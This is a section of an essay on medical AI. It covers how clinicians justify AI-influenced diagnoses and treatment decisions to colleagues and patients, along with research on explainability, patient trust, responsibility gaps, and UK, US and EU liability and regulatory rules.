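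## Defending the decision to colleagues and patients

A colleague who doubts Dr Parker's plan can open the same scan and argue with her about the clot. Her patient, who has to live with the result, can't do that. Either may object to her decision, and she owes both an answer.

### Replaying the video

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed an AI system to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to a baby's developing brain. The system analyses a three-minute video of a baby moving and gives a risk between 0 and 100%. Specialists usually can't diagnose the disorder confidently until the child is one or two years old, and they rely heavily on intuition, which one described as a "gut feeling". The doctors' own judgement was therefore also hard to explain.

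Three clinicians at a hospital tried the system with nine infants. They examined each infant and decided on further care before the developers showed them the system's prediction. The developers revised the software between infants. One researcher spent 73 hours watching the clinicians work.

The developers had expected to need technical explanations, such as SHAP values, but when they asked the clinicians what they wanted, the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them the prediction alone. The first infant's risk was 1%, which matched the clinicians' own conclusion, and they shrugged. The second infant's risk was also 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

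The developers worked out how to answer her by watching the clinicians disagree. One clinician thought an infant showed signs of cerebral palsy, but her two colleagues did not. She went to the moment in the video where she had noticed the signs and played a ten-second clip three times, pointing at the screen. After the third replay, both colleagues said they could see what she meant, though nobody had put it into words, and the three agreed to examine the child again.

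The developers then added a graph with a separate risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could find and replay the highest-scoring clips. The third infant had an overall risk of 8%, and Hanne wondered why it was not 0 or 1%. The graph rose in the last 30 seconds, and when she and a colleague replayed that part, they saw a clenched fist and an oddly placed foot. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence. They could now say what might have raised the score and why it didn't worry them.

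The system gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She replayed the video and scored the baby's movements with a standard assessment, on which the baby did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely. If another doctor had challenged them, they could have pointed to the video, the assessment and the plan, although they had no idea how the system had arrived at 76%.

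Like a heat map, the graph shows where to look but not what the model responded to, which may not have been the fist. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians assume that the system reasons as they do and give its output too much weight. The study tracked what the clinicians trusted but not which children turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it can't show that the graph improved their judgement. One author may benefit financially if the system goes on sale.

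Sporsem and colleagues connect their findings to the computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal that software should present evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one and giving reasons for it. A doctor who has seen evidence on both sides is better prepared for a colleague's objection. Reviewing that evidence takes longer, though, which may disappoint a hospital that bought the system to save time.

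### Colleagues who take different sides over an output

Replaying the clip worked because all three clinicians could recognise the signs once they were looking at the right moment. Colleagues can also disagree about how much to trust the software. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They then accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of those cases. Residents, who are still training in the specialty, accepted it more often (84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents) than professors did (65.8%). A professor and a resident could therefore easily disagree about the same output.

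The professor's rank would have been a weak defence. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents. When clinicians of any rank accepted the AI's diagnosis, they were right 95.9% of the time. On this task, a doctor who overrules the system needs to show colleagues something specific in the image.

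Cancer treatment is harder to settle this way. Hospitals bring surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and others together in multidisciplinary meetings, often called tumour boards, to agree on a plan for each patient. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* compares one such board's decisions on 100 patients with ChatGPT's recommendations and reports 76.4% agreement. That figure is probably Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because the paper also gives kappa as 0.764 and a percentage of 100 patients would be a whole number. If so, the raw agreement was higher. Most of the disagreements involved patients who needed an individualised decision.

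*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, a smaller comparison, had similar results. The tumour board and the chatbot both followed the guidelines completely in 17 of 30 cases. The chatbot was more likely to depart from the guidelines when the board did. Its advice conflicted seriously with the board's in only one case where the board had followed the guidelines completely.

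Disagreement with AI therefore seems to be most common where specialists would also disagree with one another. According to the review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, some boards overruled guideline-based advice because of facts the AI had not been given: the patient had another illness, had suffered side effects from earlier treatment or did not want the treatment. A doctor can defend such a decision by naming the missing fact. The review also warns against treating a board's decision as the correct answer, since boards differ among themselves.

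These studies mostly compare two sets of recommendations. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* calls for research on AI in live meetings, where an output might change how specialists argue. For example, a surgeon who is losing an argument might cite the chatbot as an extra vote. This adds nothing to the surgeon's argument if the chatbot only repeats the guideline the surgeon has already cited.

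Trainees are in the weakest position at such a meeting, because they may defer to the system and drop a sound objection. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) calls this an educational blind spot and suggests that teachers work through each conflict in four stages: surface, explore, evaluate and decide. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* describes a "reasoning-first" approach, in which trainees list their own diagnoses before they consult AI. Neither proposal has experimental support yet, but a trainee who has written down a diagnosis and the evidence for it has something to defend. Many trainees have had no preparation for this. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a workshop whose designers found that residents in their programme were already using AI for clinical questions, although the curriculum included no formal teaching on how to appraise its recommendations.

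### What a patient can ask for

A patient can ask for the reasons for a recommendation, alternatives to it, a second opinion or care without AI. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a right to say "I disagree" is empty unless patients can get the information they need to contest a diagnosis. They list thirteen items of information, covering the data, possible bias, the system's performance and the division of work between the system and the staff. The table groups these items into questions and adds what a clinician could say if the system were opaque.

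| Patient's question | What the clinician can say |
|---|---|
| What information about me did it use? | The types of data and where they came from |
| Could it be biased against people like me? | Whose data the developers used, who labelled the data and how anyone tested for bias |
| How good is it? | Its error rates and the tests behind them |
| What in my case led to this result? | What the clinician found independently, but not what the system relied on |
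| What else could it be, and when would you reconsider? | The clinician's own alternatives, and any that the system lists |
| Who decided, and who is responsible? | What the software did, what the staff did and who answers for it |

Ploug and Holm present contestability as a weaker demand than many versions of explainability, and a clinician can answer most of these questions without knowing how the network reached its output. But one of the thirteen items is the key input data behind the decision, which explanatory opacity conceals and which may be what the patient most wants to know. Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality* describes an analysis by Anshu Ankolekar, who observes that even very experienced clinicians often cannot answer "Why did the computer conclude this?" both accurately and usefully.

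A dissatisfied patient may want a second opinion. Ploug and Holm think another independent AI system could provide one. A second system might catch a mistake if it learned from different data. It would do little for a patient who wanted reasons, because she would have two outputs and no explanation of either. For the woman with headaches, a second radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the mark would be more useful.

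Ploug and Holm also defend a right to refuse AI altogether. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) distinguishes a weak right to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning performed entirely by AI from a strong right to refuse any that involves AI at all. The weak right does not cover decision support, because a clinician is always involved. The paper rejects the strong right as too broad and increasingly impractical as AI spreads through medicine. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts a limited right to refuse any involvement of AI and bases it on autonomy and social pluralism. If the right depended on patients having rational concerns, someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

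The practical objection is strong when the software has already run. The radiologist cannot forget the mark on the woman's artery, and it would be wrong to ignore a possible aneurysm because the patient dislikes AI. As a more modest alternative, a hospital could still offer her a recommendation from a doctor who has not seen the output.

### Whether doctor and patient can share an opaque recommendation

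Bjerring and Busch identify two ideals in patient-centred medicine, one of which is that doctors should treat patients as people with their own values and circumstances. A black-box AI system does not seriously threaten this ideal, because doctor and patient can still discuss those values and look for another treatment if the AI's recommendation conflicts with them.

The other ideal is that patients should be equal partners in the decision. Doctor and patient should reach a "shared mind", in which both understand the symptoms and how they bear on the diagnosis and treatment. Bjerring and Busch argue that a black box makes this impossible. If nobody can say why the system matched this patient's data with this recommendation, the doctor has no such understanding to share. Gerdes (2025) calls the danger "double paternalism", since the doctor has to defer to the system and the patient then has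 to defer to the doctor.

Blackman and Veerapen endorse the usual reply, which they collect from several writers, that informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. They add a comparison with idiopathic illnesses, whose cause nobody knows, and with diagnoses of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Hardly anyone argues that patients with these diagnoses cannot consent to treatment, so Blackman and Veerapen suspect a double standard.

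Comparing an opaque AI output to the diagnosis of an idiopathic illness confuses the cause of an illness with the grounds for diagnosing it. A doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic illness can't say why the patient has it, but can list the symptoms and test results that led to the diagnosis, and the patient can dispute them. With an opaque output, even those grounds may be missing. Bjerring and Busch also argue that in ordinary medicine, a doctor who can't explain something can usually find an expert who can, but there may be no such expert for a deep neural network.

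Even so, the reply is right about consent. The woman with headaches can validly consent to the angiogram if she knows how likely an aneurysm is, the risks of the procedure and her alternatives. She may still want an explanation. Some writers whom Blackman and Veerapen quote argue that an explanation can help a patient accept an upsetting diagnosis and that it shows respect for her dignity. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that patients differ in how much they want to take part in decisions.

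The loss of autonomy also depends on how the system presents its advice. One writer in Blackman and Veerapen's review attributes the threat to a lack of choice rather than opacity. A patient who hears only "the system recommends surgery" can't compare surgery with other treatments. If the doctor can set out three treatments, with the chances of cure and the side effects of each, the doctor and patient can discuss what matters to the patient even though neither knows how the system ranked the treatments.

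### Patients who doubt AI-based advice

Few patients seem to reject AI advice outright. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* surveyed men whose prostate cancer was being monitored instead of treated. 3.7% would not consider an AI recommendation to continue monitoring, and 4.5% flatly rejected one to start treatment. But none would fully accept the treatment recommendation as it stood. Most often, they would consider the advice and then consult a professional or do their own research. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted to know which human had made the decision.

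Opacity may explain some of patients' distrust of advice that relies on AI. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,185 US adults six medical scenarios with advice from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator or a doctor using AI. The odds that participants trusted the advice were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator, and the odds that they intended to follow it were 16% lower. The researchers had told participants beforehand that a calculator can easily explain its prediction and that AI cannot always do so. Participants may have been reacting to that difference or just to the words "artificial intelligence".

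Patients can also use an AI output against their doctor. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a scan had found a nodule in their lung. In one version, the radiologist put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and advised another scan in six months, while the AI put it at 5–15% and advised more imaging immediately.

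| Who advised what | Participants who followed the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advised waiting | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI both advised waiting | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised immediate imaging, AI advised waiting | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised waiting, AI advised immediate imaging | 47.9% |

Support for the radiologist fell by about 15 percentage points when the AI disagreed, but only when the radiologist wanted to do less. Participants also rated that radiologist lower as a provider. The written report in the experiment gave both measurements of the nodule without explaining why they differed, so a good explanation might have persuaded more people to wait. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a scan should expect to need a good explanation for doing so.

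If a patient objects that a recommendation came from a computer, the clinician can say whether they would recommend the same thing without the AI's output. A radiologist who has seen the bulge that the AI flagged can honestly say that they would order the angiogram no matter who or what had noticed it first. A ward doctor who has only a risk score can't say that. They should admit that the advice rests on the score, then explain how often such scores are right and what could happen if the patient refuses.

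### Patients who bring a chatbot's answer

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. In a survey by Gallup and the nonprofit West Health, 38% of those who had recently used AI for health advice had used it to research a diagnosis or condition. West Health reports that 21% of recent users said one reason they used AI was that a health professional had dismissed or ignored them in the past. A doctor who dismisses a patient's ChatGPT printout may be repeating the experience that led the patient to use ChatGPT.

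Many of these second opinions never reach the doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of people who used AI for advice on their physical health did not follow up with a professional. In a survey for the booking company Zocdoc, one in five patients had tried to hide their use of AI from their doctor, mostly for fear of being judged, according to HealthExec. When patients do mention it, the response is usually friendly. *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, from the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, reports a survey in which 59% of patients said the clinician had welcomed the information and engaged with it, while 39% described a cooler response.

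Of the 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 40.5% thought that patients' use of AI tools had a positive influence on the doctor-patient relationship, and 29.2% disagreed. In the Korean study *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, some psychiatrists reported that patients checked their advice against a chatbot. Trust sometimes grew when the two agreed, but disagreement could undermine the psychiatrist's authority or the patient's willingness to follow treatment. Patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* instead lost trust in the chatbot when it contradicted their physician. The psychiatric and cancer studies both relied on people's own accounts, so they show that either reaction occurs but not which is more common.

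Suppose the woman with headaches pastes her scan report into a chatbot, which replies that small bulges at a branching vessel are often harmless and that she could ask about waiting. The radiologist can't dismiss this reply just because it came from a chatbot, since the general point is true and doctors consult similar models themselves. Asking what she typed is more useful. If she supplied only the written report, the chatbot could not judge the shape of this bulge. Her wording may also have affected the reply. The models that Lopez and colleagues tested shifted towards the opinions a clinician gave them, and "I'm terrified of this test, do I really need it?" could have a similar effect. The radiologist can then agree that many such bulges are harmless and explain why this one looks different.

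### One decision, two defences

Suppose the radiologist has enlarged the image and decided to recommend the angiogram. The neurosurgeon suspects a harmless widening and asks for the reasoning. The radiologist might say:

> "I read the scan as normal, and then the software marked a three-millimetre bulge where a small vessel branches off. I've enlarged it, and the vessel seems to leave from the side of the bulge, not the tip, so I doubt it's a harmless widening. At Northwell, about half the marks on scans that a radiologist had called normal were aneurysms, but I have no figure for bulges this small. I can't tell you why the software marked it. If you can show me an image where the vessel leaves from the tip, I'll reconsider."

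To the woman, the radiologist might say:

> "When I first read your scan, I saw nothing wrong. A computer program then marked a spot on one of your arteries, and when I looked again I saw what may be a small bulge, called an aneurysm. I think it's more likely than not that you have one, but I could be wrong, and the program can't tell us why it marked that spot. The test I'm suggesting should give us a clearer answer, but it carries a small risk of stroke. You could instead have another scan in a few months. That avoids the risk from the test, but we'd be unsure until then, and an aneurysm could bleed in the meantime. Another radiologist can look at your scan first if you'd like. What worries you most?"

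The radiologist's defence to the neurosurgeon depends on where the vessel leaves the bulge, because the neurosurgeon can check that detail and correct the radiologist if it is wrong. The patient can't check it, and hearing about it would not help her choose. She needs to know what each option could do to her, which the neurosurgeon already knows. If the radiologist gave the neurosurgeon the patient's version, the neurosurgeon would find almost nothing in it to dispute.

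The two defences still have to be consistent. In both, the clinician admits that the first reading was normal and that nobody knows why the software marked the spot. Telling the neurosurgeon that the finding is uncertain but telling the woman that she has an aneurysm would mislead her, even if the angiogram later confirmed the aneurysm.

If the neurosurgeon objects, the radiologist may ask for a reason and keep the recommendation if the reason is poor, but the woman doesn't have to give a reason. She may accept every fact the radiologist has told her and still prefer months of uncertainty to a small risk of stroke.

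## Who is accountable when the decision goes wrong

Suppose the woman with headaches chooses the angiogram and has a stroke during it, and the images show that the bulge was a harmless widening. Her family will ask the radiologist to explain what happened, because professional rules make clinicians responsible for decisions that software influenced. But the radiologist did not build the software, may have had no say in buying it, and cannot find out why it marked that spot.

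### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what the machine does because the operator controls it and can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that learning machines weaken both conditions. The developers did not write the rule that produced the harmful output, and the user could not foresee that output, so it may be unfair to blame anyone.

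This argument is flawed because people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the particular harm. The radiologist did not know that this mark was a false alarm, but did know that about half of such marks are. Hospital managers chose the software and decided whether to test it on local patients. They had full control over those choices, however opaque the network is. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If a patient dies from a drug reaction that no doctor could have predicted, most people would call it bad luck.

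Even when nobody can be blamed for a harm, other forms of responsibility may still hold. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability from three other kinds of responsibility: explaining one's conduct to those affected, answering to the public as an official, and feeling obliged to prevent the next accident. A compensation fund could pay the woman's family without fulfilling any of these three. Ibrahim and Hudson, who work at a hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS), focus mainly on explanation. They use "responsibility gap" to mean harm that nobody can adequately explain or justify, which is the kind of gap that explanatory opacity makes worse.

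### Clinicians who absorb the blame

Others fear that there will be no accountability gap because the clinician will be held responsible. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks". A clinician who signs off on a system's recommendations may draw liability away from the people who designed and bought the system.

The warning comes from a study of simulated consultations in two specialties. Experienced NHS clinicians decided whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin, or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. Actors played the patients, and the researchers controlled a mock-up AI that came in six versions. Some only drew attention to relevant information, while others recommended a treatment. In another arrangement, the AI dealt with the patient outside the consultation and the clinician later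 approved or vetoed its decision. Both the clinicians and the actors believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

This is evidence of what clinicians expect, which matters because Lawton and colleagues think frightened clinicians will switch AI off. It is only partly right about who pays. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. Its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, published alongside a national report in September 2026, says NHS Resolution's schemes cover care that involves AI. They cover staff who use a tool their organisation has not approved, as long as they use it to care for NHS patients in the course of their employment. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer.

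An NHS hospital doctor is therefore unlikely to pay the woman's family personally. But the doctor may still face a complaint, an investigation or a hearing before the professional regulator, and an indemnity scheme cannot remove that burden. Doctors in private practice, and in countries without such a scheme, face greater financial risk. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argued in June 2026 that they should not automatically bear liability for tools that others developed, supplied or implemented, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

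### What professional bodies expect

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the UK, holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with the help of digital systems. Its general guidance also contains a close precedent for the duty to defend. In the 2013 edition of *Good Medical Practice*, the GMC already told doctors to be prepared to explain and justify their decisions and actions. Doctors have to justify the decision under that wording, but not each tool that contributed to it, so a radiologist could meet the requirement by pointing to the shape of the artery.

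The American Medical Association also expects physicians to exercise judgement, but its policy assigns more of the liability to others. Since 2019 it has held that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and avert harm. It wants employers and insurers to be liable if they require doctors to use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks, and it wants developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis. In 2025 it added that clinical AI should provide explanations physicians can interpret and act on, and that someone other than the developer should judge whether it does. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them, but its test of who could have prevented the harm is reasonable.

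The World Health Organization went further towards collective responsibility in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. It was concerned that when many people contribute to a system, each can blame the others. It suggested holding everyone involved in developing and deploying the system responsible, without first requiring proof of fault. This would encourage all of them to prevent harm, but a hospital committee would still have to work out whom to question about a particular scan.

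UK regulators have not settled the matter either. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the GMC and other health regulators, commissioned a workshop in February 2026 on how to support professionals who use AI. Smith and Ives (2026) report in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors* that one of the workshop's four main questions was who should be accountable for harm.

### A sepsis patient whose pulse looked normal

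Ibrahim and Hudson test the clinician's position with an invented case. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling generally unwell, lethargic and mildly confused. Her vital signs are borderline but do not reach the usual thresholds for calling a senior doctor. An AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock.

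Reviewers then discover that she takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Infection usually raises the heart rate, and the model had learned to weight it heavily. The drug kept her pulse down, which made her look safer than she was. The clinicians cannot establish why the system discounted her confusion, or how much each fact contributed to the score. The vendor refuses to disclose the model's design or weighting, citing commercial secrecy.

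Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish what they call structural opacity from ordinary medical uncertainty. Doctors often do not know why a patient deteriorated, but others can question them about what they saw and thought. The design of a structurally opaque system prevents this kind of inquiry. Ibrahim and Hudson conclude that using such systems for high-risk decisions is presumptively wrong if doing so foreseeably stops clinicians from justifying themselves to patients. They do not apply this conclusion to low-risk uses, such as predicting who will miss an appointment, where the worst result of an error is a wasted reminder.

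However, the case combines two obstacles, the vendor's secrecy and the complexity of the neural network. The secrecy is a choice, which a contract could have ruled out. The complexity is harder to remove, but the hospital can investigate how the model behaves without reading its weights. Staff could run the same version again with the woman's data and change only her pulse. If her recorded pulse of 88 gave a risk of 6% and a pulse of 118 gave 31%, the hospital would know that the masked heart rate was enough to keep her score low. Staff could also remove her confusion from the record. If the score stayed at 6%, they would know that her confusion had not affected it.

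Rerunning the model could therefore provide much of what Ibrahim and Hudson expect of a meaningful explanation, and an audit of earlier patients on beta-blockers could show how reliable the model is for people like her. The hospital can do this only if it still has the version that produced the score and permission to run it, so access for investigations is more useful to it than a list of weights.

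A general warning before the harm would also have helped more than an explanation of her score afterwards. If the triage staff had known that the system relied heavily on heart rate, they could have distrusted its low scores for anyone on a beta-blocker. In Ursin and colleagues' scheme, such a warning belongs to interpretability. The same drug could distort a doctor's judgment or a paper chart's score if either relied on the pulse. Doctors already learn in training to allow for that, but they can't allow for it in a system if nobody tells them what the system relies on.

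### Whether opacity defeats the duty of candour

In England, the statutory duty of candour applies to healthcare organisations after a serious safety incident. Under Regulation 20 of the rules made under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, the organisation must tell the patient truthfully what it knows about what happened, apologise, and say what further enquiries it thinks appropriate. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that AI's opacity may undermine clinicians' ability to do this.

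This is too strong as a claim about the statute, because they accept in the same paper that the duty does not require certainty or omniscience. The hospital can tell the sepsis patient that software rated her as low risk, that staff delayed a senior review because of this, that her beta-blocker probably hid a warning sign, and that the vendor has refused to explain the score. A letter stating these known facts would be candid. A hospital that left out the software, or blamed the delay only on a busy night, would breach the duty, but the score's opacity would not have forced it to.

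Ibrahim and Hudson also appeal to what they call justificatory accountability, the ability to explain how staff reached a decision. This is a moral demand that goes beyond Regulation 20. They support it with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, the UK Supreme Court case on what doctors must tell patients before treatment, but admit that the case concerned informed consent. The case therefore gives only indirect support for a duty to explain a triage score after the event.

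The paper still makes a good argument that a duty to disclose known facts becomes easier to satisfy the less an organisation knows. A hospital that signs a contract letting the vendor keep everything secret can be candid and still tell the patient almost nothing. Hospitals should therefore secure the right to investigate before they buy, and a vendor's refusal should count against using its system for emergency patients. The duty of candour doesn't require this, so purchasing rules or device regulation would have to.

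### Following, rejecting or ignoring the advice

Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* summarises the two cases English courts use to judge the standard of care in negligence claims. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way. *Bolitho* (1998) added that the professionals' opinion must be logically defensible.

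The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes non-binding statements on how existing law applies to new technology, published one on AI in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis of what that statement means for medicine, expects *Bolam* to remain central. A court would ask experts what a reasonable professional would have done with that tool for that task in that situation. A doctor who did not understand the tool well enough would find it harder to show reasonable care. The taskforce's statement also accepts that failing to use an effective system could be negligent.

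| What the doctor did | How the patient could argue negligence | What would help the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice that was wrong | No responsible doctor would have relied on it without a check | A check recorded at the time, and test results in similar patients |
| Rejected advice that was right | The reason for rejecting it was not logical | A finding that contradicted the advice |
| Did not use an available system | Its record made refusing to use it illogical | Evidence that it performed poorly in such patients |

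A radiologist who closes every alert unread would struggle to satisfy *Bolitho*, even if many colleagues did the same, because the ignored marks turn out to be aneurysms about half the time. A radiologist who enlarged the image and saw a small vessel leave from the tip of the bulge has a logical reason for dismissing the mark, even if a later bleed proves the dismissal wrong. Neither radiologist's defence requires knowing why the software made the mark. But a doctor who followed a risk score with no other evidence would have to rely on the score's test results, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept that as understanding the tool.

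In the sepsis case, the staff can say that the woman's observations did not reach the usual thresholds. NHS Resolution lists questions a court might ask, including whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether staff followed their training, and whether anyone disregarded a known limitation. If the vendor had warned the hospital about beta-blockers and the hospital had not passed the warning on to the ward, the hospital would be largely at fault. Clyde & Co notes that an NHS trust cannot delegate its duty of care, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The trust can sue the developer afterwards for a contribution.

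The woman would also have to prove that negligence caused her harm, and this could defeat her claim. In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients like her go into shock when a senior review is late, and 35 do when it is prompt. Prompt review would therefore have prevented shock in 25 of the 60, or about 42%. She would then fail to show that the delay probably caused her shock, because the law requires a probability above 50%. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply a more generous test to AI, which can be met if the negligence materially contributed to the damage. Clyde & Co adds that claimants may find it hard to show what an AI system would have produced if it had been used properly, which is another reason for hospitals to preserve old versions.

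English law also has a gap when a doctor reasonably follows wrong advice from an AI tool. The negligence claim against the doctor fails, so the patient has to pursue the developer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but its definition of a product does not clearly cover software on its own. The law firm Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count but a chatbot probably would not. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the definition. Until Parliament changes it, a patient harmed by a tool that everyone used carefully may receive no compensation.

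### Mock jurors and the cases so far

American law also judges doctors against a professional standard. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers cases of both right and wrong AI advice and concludes that a physician who provides standard care is generally safe from liability, whatever the AI recommended. This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and makes it hard for a system to improve care by recommending something unusual, even when the recommendation is right.

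Jurors may not follow legal theory when they judge physicians. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four invented cases in which an AI system recommended a standard or unusual drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Physicians who rejected an unusual dose and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. Participants seem to have valued both normal practice and following the AI's advice, so a physician who overruled it could lose some of the protection that standard care provides in legal theory.

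A later experiment is closer to the aneurysm case. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 US adults about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI had found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
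| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI had flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist gained little protection, because the share of participants siding with the patient did not differ significantly from the share without AI. When the AI caught it, that share was 14 to 17 percentage points higher than without AI. Some of this increase is reasonable, because a radiologist who received a warning had a chance to look again. But participants knew that the warning was correct, while a radiologist who gets warnings for both aneurysms and false alarms does not. Participants who were told how often such AI results were wrong judged the radiologist less harshly. The software's false alarm rate is therefore useful in court as well as in an argument with a neurosurgeon.

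These participants read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Any of these differences could shrink or enlarge the effect. The results also have little bearing on England, where a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. A radiologist who had read about the experiment might order tests for every mark, including the false alarms, exposing patients to risk to protect the radiologist's own legal position.

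Court decisions offer little guidance. NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI-assisted treatment. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha found few US rulings on AI in medicine and drew lessons mostly from disputes about ordinary software. One early action by a public authority was against a vendor, Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. In 2024 the company settled with the attorney general of Texas over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the summaries contained fabricated information. It denied wrongdoing. The case did not concern an injured patient, but it matters to doctors who defend a decision with a vendor's accuracy figure, because their defence depends on that figure being correct.

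### What the statutes require a clinician to explain

Most of the legislation on opaque AI binds developers and hospitals, and affects clinicians indirectly.

| Rule | Applies from | What the clinician has to be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing directly, but the developer must supply enough information to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | What the system can and cannot do, and what its output means |
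| EU AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026 | The part AI played and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Usually nothing, because a person makes the decision |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Nothing, though clinical records may help to prove a defect |
| US test for exempt software | 2016 | The basis of the recommendation, well enough not to rely mainly on the software |

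The AI Act applies its main duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment (Annex I) and AI used to triage emergency patients (Annex III). Article 13 requires instructions that cover a system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, watch for automation bias and disregard its advice. Together these requirements come close to interpretability in Ursin and colleagues' sense, but neither article clearly requires a reason for every output.

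In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the European Commission has proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's high-risk requirements, with a power to restore some of those requirements later. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which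 represents German testing organisations, warned that the exemptions could create new risks for patients.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives patients a right of their own. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly and adversely affects someone, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not change the Act's general application date (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), so the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a hospital could argue that the right has no effect before then.

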